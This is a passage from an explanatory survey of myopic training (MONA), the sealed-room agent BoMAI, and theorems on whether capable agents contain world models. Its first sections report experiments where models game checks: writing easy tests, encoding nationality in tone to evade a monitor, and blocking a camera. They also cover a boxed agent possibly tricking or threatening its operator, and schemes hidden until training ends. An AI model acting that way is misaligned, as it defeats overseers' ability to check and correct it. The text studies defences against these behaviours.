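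*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. It focuses on hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test now in order to pass it later. The agent is trained only on the reward for its current action, which is the same as setting γ to 0. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer judges how useful the action will be later and adds this judgement to the reward. The overseer must not base the judgement on what actually happens afterwards.

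In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for tests that were correct, even if they were too easy. Suppose hard and easy tests both earn 1, and the code then earns 0.6 on hard tests and 1 on easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 1.6 for hard tests and 2 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA leaves the later reward out of the first step, so hard and easy tests both count as 1 and easy tests have no advantage. In the actual experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to write easy tests. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

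Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

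In the remaining experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward for pushing both into the hole, but an agent with a horizon of one step did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera.

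The protection depends on the overseer judging actions without using their outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced that judgement with the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that contains the expected test answers. It also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and which training with MONA would probably not find. They recommend the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but not for current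 ones, where they think better monitoring is enough.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit the horizon with a physical barrier. Their agent, *BoMAI*, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI maximises its reward in the current episode only. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when it can no longer change that episode's rewards, so power outside the room is useless to it. Neither the world nor BoMAI's memory is reset between episodes.

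At the start of each episode, BoMAI either plans with the world model it considers most probable or lets a human mentor choose all the actions. It is more likely to choose the mentor when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the mentor takes control less often over time. If the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those BoMAI considers, its expected reward falls noticeably short of the mentor's in only finitely many episodes.

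The barrier doesn't help if BoMAI misunderstands where its rewards come from. BoMAI might model the reward as the number the operator types, or as the number in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the door opens. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. With the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

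Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies the weight by a factor β below 1, so with β = 0.1, ten extra units make a model's prior weight ten billion times smaller. They assume that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. The probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models then tends to 1 as β tends to 0.

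The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Among game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, those that played in larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also applies only in the limit. For the time before that, there is an informal argument that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving the world outside. No computer could run BoMAI itself.

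BoMAI also gives up some usefulness. The operator has to judge its work before the episode ends, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. They also note that BoMAI might threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can refuse to act.

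### Short-sighted training and long-term goals

BoMAI is programmed to calculate the plan with the highest reward in the current episode, whereas a neural network trained with MONA contains no such instruction. Training makes high-reward actions more likely, but it doesn't specify what the network will optimize. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

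Richard Ngo raised a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020, arguing that a model may learn to pursue goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method removes only training's incentive for multi-step hacks. If developers give a model a particular character, for example, it might pursue hacks that training never directly encouraged.

Suppose two networks take the same actions throughout training. One aims only for the overseer's next approval, while the other seeks approval because it expects this to help it reach a goal that lies years ahead. They get the same rewards, so training does not favour either one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hidden schemes will probably put a network at some disadvantage during training, which would then discourage them. But training would not discourage a scheme that brings no such disadvantage or that starts only after training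 has ended.

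## What can be inferred about an agent whose regret is bounded on tasks of finite depth?

Researchers also use standards of performance as premises. They assume an agent does well on some set of tasks and ask what else must be true of it, such as whether it must know how its environment works. Perfect agents are the easiest to reason about, but conclusions about them may not hold for any agent someone could build. Suppose an observer watches an agent that always tosses coin 1. If the agent is perfect, coin 1 must be at least as good as coin 2. If the agent may fall short of the best by 0.1 per step, the observer learns only that coin 1's bias is at most 0.1 below coin 2's.

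The "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, has a related weakness. People often take it to mean that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a controller has a deterministic policy if it makes its environment as predictable as possible. Such a policy might take the same action in every state. They start instead from an imperfect agent and aim for a more definite conclusion.

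### Failure rate and depth

The environment is a communicating MDP, so it has no traps. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and no rewards. A *world model* is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A composite goal gives the agent a choice of sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

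A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every composite goal of depth n or less,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability of success under any policy.

If the best policy succeeds half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. This bounds a form of regret, measured in probability of success. The agent may use its whole history but must not randomise.

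### How a choice reveals a probability

In the coin environment, let the state be the side that came up last. An observer wants to know how likely coin 1 is to land heads when tossed after tails. The true probability is 0.6. Call each such toss an attempt. After heads, the agent keeps tossing until tails comes up and it can make another attempt. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal:

- toss coin 1 first, and then get heads on at most k of the next ten attempts, or
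- toss coin 2 first, and then get heads on more than k of them.

The first toss shows which alternative the agent is pursuing. The observer repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k heads | Chance of more than k heads | Perfect agent chooses | Agent with δ = 0.5 may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | more than k | more than k |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | more than k | either |
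| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k | either |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | at most k | at most k |

A perfect agent switches to "at most k" when k is 6, which gives an estimate of 0.6. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model. The observer needs only the agent's first action in each case.

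Ten attempts require a depth of 21, one for the first toss and two for each attempt. For a transition with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this bound for P = 0.6.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 101 | 0.073 | 0.219 |
| n = 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 10,001 must therefore encode the probability more accurately than one that reaches nine tenths of it at depth 101. For rare events, however, the error bound can exceed the event's probability. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

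The proof uses only these either-or goals, each of which combines many possible sequences of heads and tails. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with just two sequences are enough. For example, the agent can choose between ten heads in a row, with probability 0.0060, and a run of tails. Five tails have probability 0.0102 and six have 0.0041, so a perfect agent prefers five tails to ten heads, and ten heads to six tails. These two choices already place P between about 0.59 and 0.62. However, a hundred heads in a row has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³, so nobody could verify that an agent meets the premise for such goals by counting its successes.

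### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state. Asked for heads, it tosses the coin with the higher bias. Its choice shows that this coin's bias is at least as high as the other's, but coin 1 could still have any bias from 0 to 1, because the two biases might be equal and either choice would then be optimal. They prove that no procedure can derive a useful bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

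With a one-step goal, the agent compares how likely two actions are to bring about the same outcome. In the either-or goal, the first action is only a signal, so the agent compares different outcomes of the same later action, and this comparison reveals the probability. An agent designed with a short horizon may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to act optimally on one-step goals.

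### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
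|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked well for the agents that did well on average. The errors that remain at great depth probably come from the agents' own mistakes, since even 10,000 steps give only about 100 trials of each action in each state.

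But these agents were built to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It is not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence for agents that learn only values. For each goal, these agents estimate the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. This estimate should equal the average, over possible next states, of the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing. Each goal therefore gives one equation for the unknown transition probabilities. In a maze with one goal, two rooms at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so the values don't show which room an action leads to. A second goal that is closer to one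 of the rooms gives them different values, so the agent's estimate for the action then shows which room it leads to.

Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a small grid of four connected rooms from agents trained on one goal when moves were certain, four when there was random wind, and twenty when the agent was sometimes teleported. They used the agents' internal value estimates, so the experiment did not test the theorem about behaviour, but it does show that an agent trained without a model can end up with an accurate one.

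### Agents that cope with changes to the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a similar result for agents whose environment changes while their goal stays the same. The agent makes a single decision, which affects its reward but nothing else in the environment. Before the decision, someone may intervene on the environment, for instance by fixing the value of a variable, and the agent knows which intervention took place.

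Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1. Some intervention makes Y equal to 1 with an unknown probability q. An observer applies this intervention with probability m and otherwise sets Y to 0, so Y is 1 with probability mq. A perfect agent changes its guess when mq passes 1/2. If this happens at m = 0.625, q must be 0.8. The observer can find out whether another variable influences Y by repeating the test with that variable held at different values.

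Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this kind, perfect decisions under every such mixture determine a complete causal model of the variables that affect the reward. They then allow regret of up to δ and show that, for small δ, the error in the model grows in proportion to δ and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

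Their theorem does not cover MDPs, where actions change later states. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions affect the environment.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose the state includes a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading, which always change together. To pursue any goal, the agent only needs to know the transition probabilities, which describe how its actions affect the pair. If someone then warms the thermometer by hand, the agent also needs to know that the room's temperature causes the reading, not the reverse.

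### Is the model inside the agent?

Being able to calculate a world model from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, and leave open whether the agent plans with it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs.

The extreme case is a look-up table that lists the right action for every situation. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that real systems have too little memory for such a table. This is convincing if the table must cover all goals of a given depth, whose number grows extremely fast, but less so if it covers only the goals that the proof needs. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 values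 of k for each, the table needs 200,000 yes-or-no answers for the first actions, which fit into 25 kilobytes. Whoever filled it in correctly would need to know the transition probabilities, and the table would contain them as the values of k at which the answer changes. Under the theorem, it would count as containing a world model, although it could not simulate anything by itself.

### Hidden states and random choices

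Real agents seldom see the whole state of their environment, and many randomise. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases if δ is below 1/2. This method needs the limit because an agent that picks between the two alternatives at random, and then pursues its choice as well as possible, always reaches at least half of the best success rate, even though nothing can be inferred from its choices.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it looks. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to judge correctly which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if delay carried a penalty.

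### Does any present system meet the premise?

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the premise is unrealistic for agents in a big world. It considers suboptimal deterministic agents that act only on the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent exceeds that rate at some depth. Small shortfalls can multiply. An agent with 99 per cent of the best chance of success at each of 69 stages has about half the best chance overall. One therefore can't get an arbitrarily accurate model from such an agent by holding δ fixed and letting n grow without limit.

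One proposal is to check each transition separately. The agent chooses between the goals of exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, which identifies the transition's probability more precisely. For P = 0.6, δ = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.0075, compared with 0.049 under the bound of Richens and colleagues. In a maze with 625 states, an agent planned well when its task depended on transitions that had passed the check, and often got stuck when it depended on others. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can show where an agent's knowledge is reliable but can't supply probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

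Khetarpal and colleagues relax the premise in another way in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They require the agent to do well only on average over a given distribution of tasks, and derive a model of only part of the environment.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of language model agents on small grids. An agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a target succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Even perfect performance on goals this short would imply very little about a world model, because at depth 3 with δ = 0, the theorem's bound on the error for a probability of 0.6 is 0.49.
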